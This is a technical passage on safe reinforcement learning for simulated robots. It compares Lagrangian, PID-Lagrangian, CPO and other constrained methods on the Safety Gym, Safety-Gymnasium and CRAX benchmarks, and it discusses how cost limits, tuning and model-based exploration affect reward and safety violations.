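| 11 | 1.79 | 7 | 1.05 | 24 |

With the running total alone, the multiplier doesn't reach its right value until round 6, when the cost is already near its peak. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just as the cost falls back to the limit of 25. For the next few rounds the robot is far more cautious than the limit requires, and the multiplier has to fall below 1 before the cost can rise again.

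A Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero does not restrict the search until the robot has exceeded the limit. It then restricts the search too little, and later too much, so that the robot gives up behavior the designer would have allowed.

Making the multiplier change faster is not an easy remedy, because the convergence proofs for these methods require it to change more slowly than the policy, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The robot may therefore run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

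### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, which they called primal-dual optimization, on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a much narrower strip. It can cross the edges of the strip, but incurs a cost for each step outside them. In Gather, it earns 10 points for each apple and incurs 1 unit of cost for each bomb it touches. The robots were a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a humanoid. Both methods used the same trust region and line search, so the main difference was how they set the multiplier.

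CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but often over- or under-corrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, it stayed near the limit until about round 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. The multiplier had adjusted to an ant that could barely move, and it took many rounds to adjust to one that could leave the strip much faster.

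When the experimenters started the multiplier at 1,000 with the moving point, the robot stayed within the limit, but its return could be much lower. The high starting value was meant to make the robot cautious only at first, but the update rule suggests that the multiplier fell too slowly. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the multiplier can fall by at most ηd per round. With the learning rate of 0.01 and the limit of 5 used in Point-Circle, that is 0.05 per round, so a multiplier of 1,000 would need at least 20,000 rounds to reach zero. The restriction therefore lasted for practically the whole of training.

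*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns of the same trade-off. A large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

The experimenters also trained the ant in Circle with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant maximized reward but incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a policy between these extremes without anyone choosing a penalty.

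The ant probably failed at 5 because it didn't learn to run inside the strip, even though doing so would have been rewarded. However large the penalty, an ant that ran a narrow loop inside the strip would earn reward without being penalized, so standing still is never the best policy. But an ant that cannot yet steer will often leave the strip when it tries to run, and a penalty that applies from the first round discourages it from practicing. In the terms used earlier, this is a loss of either learning speed or access, and we can't tell which without knowing whether a longer run would have succeeded.

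These results favor CPO, but they come from a few simple tasks with one constraint each. Two years later, CPO did poorly on the harder tasks in Safety Gym. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that this led to a different line of work on improving the Lagrangian method.

### Correcting the lag

Engineers have long known that a controller based only on accumulated error tends to oscillate. The usual remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

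λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I × (running total of C − d) + K_D × (latest rise in C))

The running total cannot go below zero, and the derivative term responds only to increases in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives essentially the ordinary method.

The *proportional* term responds to the current violation. It produced the correction in the table, with K_P = 0.05 and K_I = 0.02. In round 4 it raised the multiplier to 0.70 instead of 0.20, and it shrank as the cost fell. As a result, the cost peaked at 38 instead of 47 and settled near the limit.

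The *derivative* term responds to a rise in cost even below the limit, and is the only one of the three that can restrict the search before the robot breaks the limit. If K_D is 0.1 in the same example, the rise from 5 to 15 in the first round makes the next multiplier 0.5, while the cost is still 10 units below the limit. The cost then rises by 5 units in the following round instead of 10.

The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once the cost has settled at the limit, so only the running total can keep the multiplier at the right value.

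Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym. The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most tasks. Raising its learning rate reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the return. On a task with a four-legged robot and a learning rate of 0.1, the cost stayed under control only because the multiplier, λ, swung between extremes. Their algorithm weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ) in each policy update, so when λ is 9, reward gets only a tenth of the weight. The robot learned almost nothing about its task in rounds when λ was high. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was fairly steady, and the robot could learn from reward in every round.

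In all four tasks with systematically varied settings, adding the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of learning rates. On the task examined most closely, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary method did not reach at any learning rate. Better control of cost therefore did not require less learning here. The ordinary method's unstable multiplier, not the limit, had caused part of its loss of return.

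As with a fixed penalty, the right multiplier depends on the scale of the reward, so a controller tuned for small rewards responds too slowly when rewards are larger. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost part of each update to the same size as the reward part. Learning curves were then nearly identical when reward scales differed by a factor of 100.

### How well the correction holds up

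Others have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task of driving a simulated car to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without. But the 1% of episodes with the highest costs reached at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. The researchers trained robots with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, making the study a counterpart of the 2017 penalty experiment. The multiplier that matched a given limit differed from task to task, and results varied widely between runs with the same multiplier. On a Circle task with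 a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier they selected gave an average cost of 4.75, so the robot left most of its allowance unused.

Spoor and colleagues then compared fixed multipliers with the ordinary update and with PID control. None was consistently best, and the ranking could change when only the cost limit changed. They tested a single PID setting, without a derivative term, so better tuning might still help. Even a method that met the limit on average could exceed it in individual runs, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one required.

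Tuning is even harder with several constraints, because a change that reduces one cost may raise another. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers in this setting and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steadily near their limits.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed both the controller and the timing of the restriction. A new policy's cost is often far above the limit, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once tends to overshoot. Their method starts with a temporary limit equal to the robot's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real one. It also estimates cost drift from causes other than the multiplier, such as the robot learning a new skill, and corrects for it directly. They report up to 74% fewer violations than with earlier Lagrangian methods, with a competitive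 return.

The temporary limit deliberately gives the robot more freedom early in training, when it has learned least about what is dangerous. That tradeoff is sensible in a simulator, but near people or fragile equipment the designer would want the opposite schedule, a strict limit that loosens as the robot learns. The results with a starting multiplier of 1,000 show that such a schedule needs a reliable way to loosen the limit, or the robot may stay cautious long after it has learned enough to be safe.

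## What Safety Gym measured

The 2017 experiments compared CPO with one Lagrangian method on five combinations of robot and task. Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared the two approaches on 18 tasks in Safety Gym, and this time the Lagrangian methods did better. The robots that kept close to the cost limit earned a third or less of the reward that an unconstrained robot earned, but the limit was only one of several causes of this gap.

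### Three robots and three tasks

Every Safety Gym task takes place on an open floor scattered with obstacles. The simplest robot, Point, slides on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forward or back. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance, but it has to learn to walk before it can reach a goal reliably.

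| Task | How the robot earns reward | What is unsafe at Level 1 | What Level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a marked spot | Hazard zones | More hazard zones, and vases |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving objects, wrong buttons | More hazard zones and moving objects |
| Push | Pushing a box to a marked spot | Hazard zones | More hazard zones, and pillars |

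Hazard zones are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through. Pillars block the robot, vases move when it bumps into them, and it has to stay out of the path of the moving objects. Combining three robots, three tasks and two levels gives 18 constrained environments. Another nine environments, at Level 0, have no hazards, so researchers can use them to check whether an algorithm can learn the task itself.

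At each step, the cost is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. A robot that takes ten steps to cross a hazard zone adds 10 to its cost, but the episode continues and the robot is not damaged. When the robot completes a goal, a new one appears somewhere else, so its return depends mainly on how many goals it completes in 1,000 steps. It also earns a small reward for every movement in the right direction.

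Safety Gym changes the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route and has to steer by a simulated lidar, which senses each kind of object separately. Ray and colleagues designed it this way because an agent could do well on many earlier benchmarks with little or no ability to generalize.

### How the scores work

The study compared CPO and four other algorithms, two of which ignore cost. *Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO) takes the same kind of step as CPO but without the cost condition. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a simpler method that also keeps each new policy close to the last one. The other two algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add an ordinary Lagrange multiplier to TRPO and PPO, without the PID correction, which came later.

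The cost limit was 25 in every task, so on average a robot could spend up to 2.5% of its steps doing something unsafe. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo trained for 100 million steps. Each algorithm had three runs per task with different random seeds, for 270 runs in all.

The researchers measured the average return, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. With 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was exactly at the limit. They preferred the cost rate to a count of violations because unsafe events below the limit also do harm. They acknowledge that the rate can mislead, because an episode cost that swings between 0 and 50 gives the same rate as a steady 25, and a long safe stretch can hide a dangerous start.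 *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies measure only the return and cost of the final policy.

Returns differ greatly between tasks, so Ray and colleagues scaled every result by PPO's result on the same task before averaging:

normalized return = return / PPO's return

normalized violation = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25)

normalized cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

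Suppose PPO finishes with a return of 20, a cost of 125 and a cost rate of 0.1, and a constrained algorithm finishes with 5, 30 and 0.03. The constrained algorithm's normalized return is 5/20 = 0.25, its normalized violation is 5/100 = 0.05, and its normalized cost rate is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. Its average training episode had a cost of 30, above the limit of 25, even though a normalized cost rate of 0.3 looks good.

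The violation score is also zero for any cost up to the limit. A robot that uses its whole allowance of 25 gets the same score as one that needlessly gives up return to keep its cost at 5.

### The results

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
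| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

These are averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training. Both Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit, and their robots acted unsafely during training about a quarter as often as PPO's. CPO earned far more reward than they did, but only by exceeding the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps to it, so CPO ranks last of the three constrained methods.

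The normalized returns varied widely with the level and the robot:

| Tasks | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.127 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Level 2 | 1.061 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 |
| Point | 1.436 | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 |

These are the scores of 2019, and later work with other algorithms and settings revised them.

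### Why CPO failed

CPO had brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in 2017, but in Safety Gym it exceeded the limit on nearly every task. On the Doggo tasks its normalized violation was 1.065, so its final policies exceeded the limit by slightly more than those of PPO, which ignores cost. TRPO's violation on the same tasks was higher, at 1.513, so the cost condition had some effect.

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors, and inferred that these tasks were harder than those CPO had been tested on before. Achiam later traced the error to CPO's predictions of the new policy's cost. CPO limits the predicted cost, and the predicted costs were within the limit, so the predictions must have been wrong. The line search could not detect this because it checks each step against the same prediction.

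*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) suggests that the violations come instead from errors in estimating the gradients and the matrix that CPO uses to calculate its step. Such errors can produce a bad proposed step, but the line search should shorten any step whose predicted cost is too high. They are therefore a less likely explanation for violations that were not predicted.

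Several features of Safety Gym probably made prediction harder. A batch for Point or Car had 30,000 steps, or only 30 episodes, each with a different layout. The ant in the 2017 experiments had about 200 episodes per batch. If costs vary equally between episodes in both settings, an average over 30 episodes is about 2.6 times as noisy as an average over 200. These errors don't simply cancel out over many rounds, because CPO chooses the step that looks best and so tends to choose steps whose cost it has underestimated.

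A Lagrangian method handles this better because it doesn't need an accurate prediction. Its multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, whereas CPO carries nothing over between rounds, so it doesn't correct for having underestimated the cost in the previous ten.

The 2019 version of CPO also lacked cost shaping, the added penalty for approaching danger. In the 2017 experiments, cost shaping almost completely made up for CPO's errors. But Achiam and colleagues found that CPO came close to meeting the limit even without cost shaping, so its absence is unlikely to explain violations this large.

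*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes new tests on Safety Gym tasks and on Circle, in which CPO had the highest return on two tasks and again broke the limit. The paper also attributes the violations to approximation errors.

### Does safety cost two thirds of the reward?

TRPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.331 means that it earned about a third of the unconstrained return. Some of the gap is surely loss at the optimum, the return that even the best permitted policy has to give up. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained algorithms to check that good performance did not bring safety automatically, and those algorithms earned their high returns partly by driving through hazards. But nobody knows the best return that the limit permits on any of these tasks, so the score doesn't show how much of the gap is loss at the optimum.

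On the Point tasks, unconstrained TRPO's return was 44% higher than unconstrained PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about 44% lower than PPO's and about 61% lower than TRPO's. The choice of reference therefore changes the apparent loss from the constraint by 17 percentage points, although the cost limit and the constrained robot are the same in both comparisons.

The best policy the limit allows must do at least as well as any policy that keeps to it, so the two Lagrangian methods also give a lower bound on what the limit allows. On the Point tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 with a violation of only 0.014, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.348 and violated the limit slightly more. The limit therefore can't explain the difference of 0.217, which is a third of PPO-Lagrangian's total gap and comes from how the algorithm learned.

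Better tuning might have closed more of the gap. Ray and colleagues set the algorithms' parameters by hand and warned that other settings might do better. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that tuning can have a large effect in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark with some similar tasks. They lowered the PPO setting that controls how far each update can move the policy from 0.3 to 0.1. This change alone raised the returns of three constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, from between 25 and 34 to about 81 on a Push task with the Point robot. The setting has nothing to do with safety, but a table of final returns would make a poor choice of it look like lower returns caused by the safety constraints.

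Tomilin and colleagues also measured how uncertainty in the results depends on the number of runs. With three runs per task, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% on either side of the average, and with five runs, 22%. If Safety Gym is similar, a score of 0.4 on a single task could have an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. Averaging over 18 tasks reduces the uncertainty to roughly a tenth of the score if the errors are independent. The overall averages are therefore much more reliable than a comparison of two algorithms on one task.

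In one episode of the newer benchmark's Goal task, an unconstrained robot went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained robot went around most of the hazards and reached 31. This suggests that the loss at the optimum can be small. One episode on an easy level proves little, but it shows that a robot that steers well can avoid most hazards without losing much time.

### Doggo did not learn to walk safely

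The Doggo tasks are the clearest case of a failure to learn. Without constraints, Doggo learned complex movements and earned high returns. With PPO-Lagrangian, its normalized return was 0.0 after 100,000 episodes. It still acted unsafely during training about 22% as often as with PPO, so some accidents would have happened without Doggo learning the tasks. Leaving out Doggo raises TRPO-Lagrangian's overall score from 0.33 to 0.47, which reduces the loss from two thirds to about half.

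The 2019 cost limit of 25 permitted policies with returns well above zero, but the algorithms did not find them. Achiam describes later runs on the Level 2 Goal task in which Doggo, with a limit of 50 and a larger network with memory, earned a return of roughly 8 to 14. If Doggo followed such a policy in half of its episodes and stood still in the rest, its average cost would be about 25 and its average return 4 to 7.

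The Lagrangian penalty probably took effect too early, as the fixed penalty of 5 seems to have done for the ant in Circle. A robot that is learning to walk runs into hazards, so the multiplier rises until standing still scores better than anything else the robot has learned to do. When the multiplier falls, Doggo can try to walk again, but it is no more skilled than before and has the same accidents. Someone could test this explanation by training Doggo on Level 0 until it walks well and only then adding the hazards and the limit. If it kept walking and stayed within the limit, the problem would lie in learning to walk and to avoid hazards at the same time.

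A longer run would show whether this is a loss of learning speed or a loss of access, but nobody tried one. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it acknowledged that the hardest tasks might be beyond the techniques of the time.

The low Level 2 scores for all three robots are similarly weak evidence that safe policies there have to be poor. Denser hazards should make safe routes longer and lower the best permitted return, but a crude mixture of two policies would earn about as much as the constrained robots did. Suppose an unconstrained robot has an average cost of 200, as happened on several of these tasks. If it ran its unsafe policy in one episode out of eight and stood still in the other seven, it would satisfy the limit of 25 and keep 0.125 of the unconstrained return. After 10,000 episodes or more, PPO-Lagrangian's average at Level 2 was 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.153.

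### What the tasks leave out

Safety Gym limits only average cost, so it is much better suited to measuring slow or failed learning than loss of access. Mistakes are also never permanent, and the layout changes every episode, so no region stays behind the same obstacle for long. A robot under a hard rule in a fixed building could lose far more access, and no one could tell that from the 2019 scores.

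Some harm during training is also unavoidable for the algorithms in the study. Ray and colleagues point out that because these algorithms learn only from recent experience, they have to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. The cost rates in the table therefore partly reflect the type of algorithm used. The researchers thought that agents with a memory of past events or a model of the environment might do better.

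Achiam calls the hazards in Safety Gym "crude representations" of those in robotics, and regards the benchmark as a test of learning procedures, not of whether a finished system is safe to use. A low violation score means that an algorithm can keep a given number below a given limit. The score does not test whether that number covers everything harmful, because in Safety Gym it does so by definition.

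The tasks also require little exploration in the ordinary sense. The robot's sensors detect the goal and each kind of hazard, and its reward at every step depends on whether it is getting closer to the goal. Its main difficulty is controlling its body well enough to act on this information. In a task where reward came only after a long sequence of correct actions, a cautious robot might never complete the sequence, and restricting its exploration could reduce its reward much more than on most of these 18 tasks.

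## What later benchmarks and algorithms changed

The safest methods in the 2019 study earned at most a third of the return that unconstrained methods did, and nobody knew how much of that loss was unavoidable under the cost limit. Later studies help answer this by comparing many methods under the same limit. If one method stays within the limit and earns a higher return than another, the limit can't explain the difference. By this test, weak learning caused most of the loss on the easier tasks and a good deal of it on the harder ones.

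### Successors to Safety Gym

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) describes a rebuilt version of Safety Gym, created partly because software the original depended on stopped receiving updates after 2021. The new benchmark keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and adds a racing car and a four-legged ant. It also has tasks with cameras, with several agents, and with robotic hands whose finger joints must stay within a narrow range. In its velocity tasks, a robot gets more reward for moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. The accompanying study covers 16 algorithms and 54 environments.

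In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built seven safe methods on the same learner, TRPO, with networks of the same size and the same training procedure. Otherwise, a gap in return could come from differences in how the methods learn as well as in how they enforce the limit. Two of the seven use a *safety layer*, which corrects the agent's chosen action before the robot carries it out.

Tomilin and colleagues ran the most informative comparison so far. Their benchmark, CRAX, simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, so each run could last 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the 2019 runs with Point and Car. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

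### Seven safe methods under one limit

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The Point robot reaches targets (Goal), pushes a block (Push) or runs in circles (Circle). A humanoid walks within a speed limit (Velocity) or under a low ceiling (Height). A six-legged spider walks with some feet off the ground (Lift), a two-legged walker steps around hazards (Pathway), and a robot arm reaches for a target (Reach). The cost limit was again an average of 25 per episode. Every method had ten runs on each task at each level.

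| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining allowance | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
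| FOCOPS | Limits the cost of each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

A method wins a task if it has the highest return among the methods whose cost is below the limit of 25. No method dominates. PPO-Lagrangian stayed below the limit most reliably, but it rarely had the highest return.

The three methods with the most wins avoid the slow multiplier of the ordinary Lagrangian method in different ways. FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced in 2020, works out the best action probabilities within a trust region and the cost limit, and trains the network to match them. P3O applies a penalty only while the policy is over the limit, and increases it for as long as the violation lasts. CRPO has no multiplier. Each update improves reward if the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise.

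The share of tasks on which a method stays within the cost limit is a harsh measure, because it counts any cost over the limit as a failure, however small the excess. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return of all eight methods, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. That counts as the same kind of failure as PPO's cost of 1,153 on a Velocity task. PPO-Lagrangian won the Goal task with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

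### How much return the limit allows

The detailed results allow a better comparison with the 2019 results. The next table gives returns as a percentage of PPO's return on the same task. The "best" columns show whichever of the seven safe methods had the highest return while staying within the limit.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, Level 1 | Best, Level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, Level 3 | Best, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
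| Goal | 94% | 94% | 27% | 218% |
| Push | 41% | 100% | 12% | 82% |
| Circle | 71% | 90% | 42% | 45% |
| Reach | 49% | 86% | 9% | 61% |
| Lift | 92% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Pathway | 109% | 111% | 19% | 39% |
| Velocity | 45% | 45% | 33% | 35% |
| Height | 53% | 93% | 51% | 71% |

Push at Level 1 is the clearest case. FOCOPS earned the same return as unconstrained PPO, with a cost of 24 instead of 228. PPO-Lagrangian lost 59% of the unconstrained return, but the cost limit required almost none of that loss.

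On two Level 1 tasks, Pathway and Height, the limit had no effect on the best policy, because even PPO stayed within it. Any shortfall in reward on these tasks therefore comes from learning or chance. An ordinary Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero should behave like PPO on such a task, yet on Height it earned about half as much reward. Single batches may have briefly exceeded the limit and raised the multiplier, or several of the ten runs may have gone badly.

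The Goal episode in which a constrained robot reached 31 goals and PPO reached 33 was typical. The constrained robot used CRPO, which over all its runs earned 91% of PPO's return and incurred a quarter of PPO's cost.

Velocity at Level 1 is the best candidate for a real loss of reward due to safety. The robot earns reward by moving fast and the limit restricts its speed, so even the best policy within the limit must give up some reward. But the exact figure of 45% is uncertain, because the PPO return used as the reference varies too much across levels. PPO ignores cost, and the levels differ mainly in the speed limit, so its return should hardly change, but it was 5,376 at Level 1, 5,966 at Level 2 and 2,583 at Level 3.

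The low scores at Level 3 are also weak evidence that a safe policy must earn little there. On Lift, no method that kept to the limit earned more than 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136. PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing, at a cost of 1.4. A robot that used PPO's policy in one episode out of six and PPO-Lagrangian's in the rest would have an average cost of about 24 and a return of 2.6. On Pathway, a robot that used PPO's policy in 57% of episodes and PPOCost's in the rest would keep to the limit and earn about 74% of PPO's return, nearly twice as much as any method earned within the limit. Much higher returns are therefore possible within the limit than the algorithms achieved, as was the case for Doggo in 2019.

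The 218% on Goal doesn't mean that the limit helped. PPO-Sauté also earned about twice as much reward as PPO on that task, though its cost of 191 was almost the same as PPO's, so avoiding hazards can't be the reason for the gain they shared. PPO-Sauté, P3O and FOCOPS also earned far more at Levels 2 and 3 than at the supposedly easier Level 1, so something else about the task or the training probably helped them.

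### Settings unrelated to safety

All the percentages depend on how well each method was tuned. Lowering the limit on each PPO update from 0.3 to 0.1 brought three safe methods to about 81 on Push. It also raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Reach from 38 to 109 and P3O's from 29 to 116. Costs stayed close to 25 or below.

The main comparison used the worse setting, 0.3, which held back only FOCOPS's rivals because FOCOPS has no such setting. With the better setting, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all overtook FOCOPS on Push, where it had won at every level. Some of FOCOPS's six wins therefore reflect the default settings more than its way of enforcing the limit.

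Tomilin and colleagues didn't include unconstrained PPO in this test. Tuning might improve it too, in which case the Level 1 percentages above are too high. The test does show that a tuned PPO-Lagrangian can earn 81 on Push within the limit, more than untuned PPO earned without one. Settings specific to safety, such as the multiplier's learning rate, generally mattered much less. For the most part, these methods already control cost well, and their remaining weakness is in learning the task.

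Changing the learning algorithm can have a similar effect. On Height at Level 1, replacing PPO with SAC raised the Lagrangian method's return from 2,719 to 4,988. SAC is an *off-policy* algorithm, which means it keeps learning from old experience instead of discarding each batch.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve constrained methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the Goal task with the Point robot, returns ranged from 6.4 to 23.8 under the same cost limit of 25. FOCOPS, the strongest method on CRAX's Goal tasks, earned 15.6 and exceeded the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 within it. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian earned only 6.4, although the two had almost exactly matched on this kind of task in CRAX. CPO earned 22.6 with a cost of 26.9, a far smaller violation than in 2019.

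The amount of training matters too. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) gave CPO three million steps on a similar task, and it scored 7.1, while their own off-policy method scored 25.6. They point out that CPO was still improving on several tasks and may need more steps. That comparison alone measures how fast the methods learn, not how well each can eventually perform.

### Tightening the limit

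Another way to measure how much safety reduces return is to change only the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return considerably more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. In theory, the best possible return is concave in the limit, but the algorithm's returns need not be, since a tighter limit may also make learning harder.

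Results from Liu and colleagues separate the two effects. They trained several off-policy methods on a Goal task with limits of 25, 15 and 5, with five runs each. Two of the methods used PID control, one with SAC as the learner and the other with TD3.

| Method | Limit 25 | Limit 15 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with PID | Return 23.9, cost 23.1 | Return 24.4, cost 11.5 | Return 22.8, cost 3.4 |
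| SAC with PID | Return 26.2, cost 26.5 | Return 15.0, cost 8.7 | Return 11.4, cost 2.9 |

Cutting the limit by 80% lowered the return by 5% with TD3 and by 56% with SAC. The best permitted policy doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, and TD3's result shows that a return of 22.8 was possible under the tightest limit. At least 11.4 of the 14.8 points that SAC lost were therefore avoidable. SAC's results also had a standard deviation of 13.7 at the tightest limit, so some of its runs probably learned almost nothing.

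This is strong evidence that a robot can navigate safely with little loss of performance, and it helps explain why early studies suggested otherwise. A tight safety limit can make a fragile learning algorithm fail completely in some runs. Averaging those runs with the successful ones makes it look as if the limit moderately reduces every robot's performance.

### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how quickly four of the methods earned reward on the Level 1 tasks and how far they exceeded the limit during training. Their violation score is the average excess over the limit, divided by the limit. A score of 1 means an average excess of 25, and periods below the limit do not offset periods above it.

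P3O learned fastest on average but also violated the limit most on every task except Circle. On Velocity its score was above 1, although its final policy was within the limit. P3O's penalty weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time, so it takes 49 increases in a row to reach 1. Until then, the robot learns almost as if there were no limit.

This early freedom seems to help on Push. When P3O's penalty grew by 5% at a time, the robot finished with a return of 63. The return was 48 with 10% growth and 29 with 30%. The final costs were similar, at 26, 25 and 23, so the limit on the finished policy can't account for much of the difference. On Goal, changing the growth rate had almost no effect.

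As Stooke and colleagues intended, PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. It learned only slightly more slowly on average. FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that stayed within the limit throughout training on Velocity, but it barely learned to move. On Push and Circle, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit. The robots could learn which behavior was unsafe only by trying it.

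### Learning about danger from a model

A robot with a model of its environment can have many of its accidents in simulation. Model-based methods record real experience, train a network to predict what each action leads to, and use the predictions to choose or practice actions. The evidence about danger still comes from real accidents, but the robot can learn from each one many times. CRAX has not yet tested model-based methods.

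*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. At each step, the algorithm samples many possible action sequences and uses its model to predict their rewards and costs. If enough sequences are predicted to stay within the cost limit, it favors those with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it favors those with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and evaluates them the same way, repeating this several times. It carries out only the first action, then plans again.

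To compare a short plan with a limit for a whole episode, the algorithm assumes that cost will continue at the same rate. If the model predicts one unsafe step in a 15-step plan, that rate would give a cost of about 67 over a 1,000-step episode, so the robot would reject the plan if the limit were 25. A faster version trains the policy on imagined 15-step sequences instead of planning while the robot acts. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the robot has only camera images.

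In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' sensor readings with camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. No method, not even unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it had with sensor readings, and the constrained methods had more trouble keeping to the limit. When the camera was outside the robot, no method learned to push the block. PPO's failure shows that much of this loss has nothing to do with constraints. But poor perception can also make a robot give up more reward to stay safe, because it can't reliably recognize the hazards it has to avoid.

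A model's predictions are least reliable where the robot has little experience, which is also where unknown dangers are. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses optimistic predictions of how the environment behaves to choose what to explore, and pessimistic ones to check the safety constraint. The paper proves that, under assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves, the robot stays safe throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

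Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that ActSafe begins with reward-free exploration, so the robot may perform badly until that phase is over. Their own algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a baseline policy that is safe but cautious. Before each action, it adds up three amounts:

- the cost so far in the episode
- the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the baseline policy
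- a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way

If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. If not, it follows the baseline policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the uncertainty penalty is 9. The total is 27, so the robot has to be cautious. After more experience nearby, the penalty falls to 4 and the total to 22, and the robot may now try the same action. (The actual calculation also discounts later costs.)

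SOOPER trains the new policy inside the model, where it can break the limit without doing harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the real robot would have switched to the baseline policy, and the agent receives that policy's expected return from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch only when it can do better than the baseline. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that make more actions permissible.

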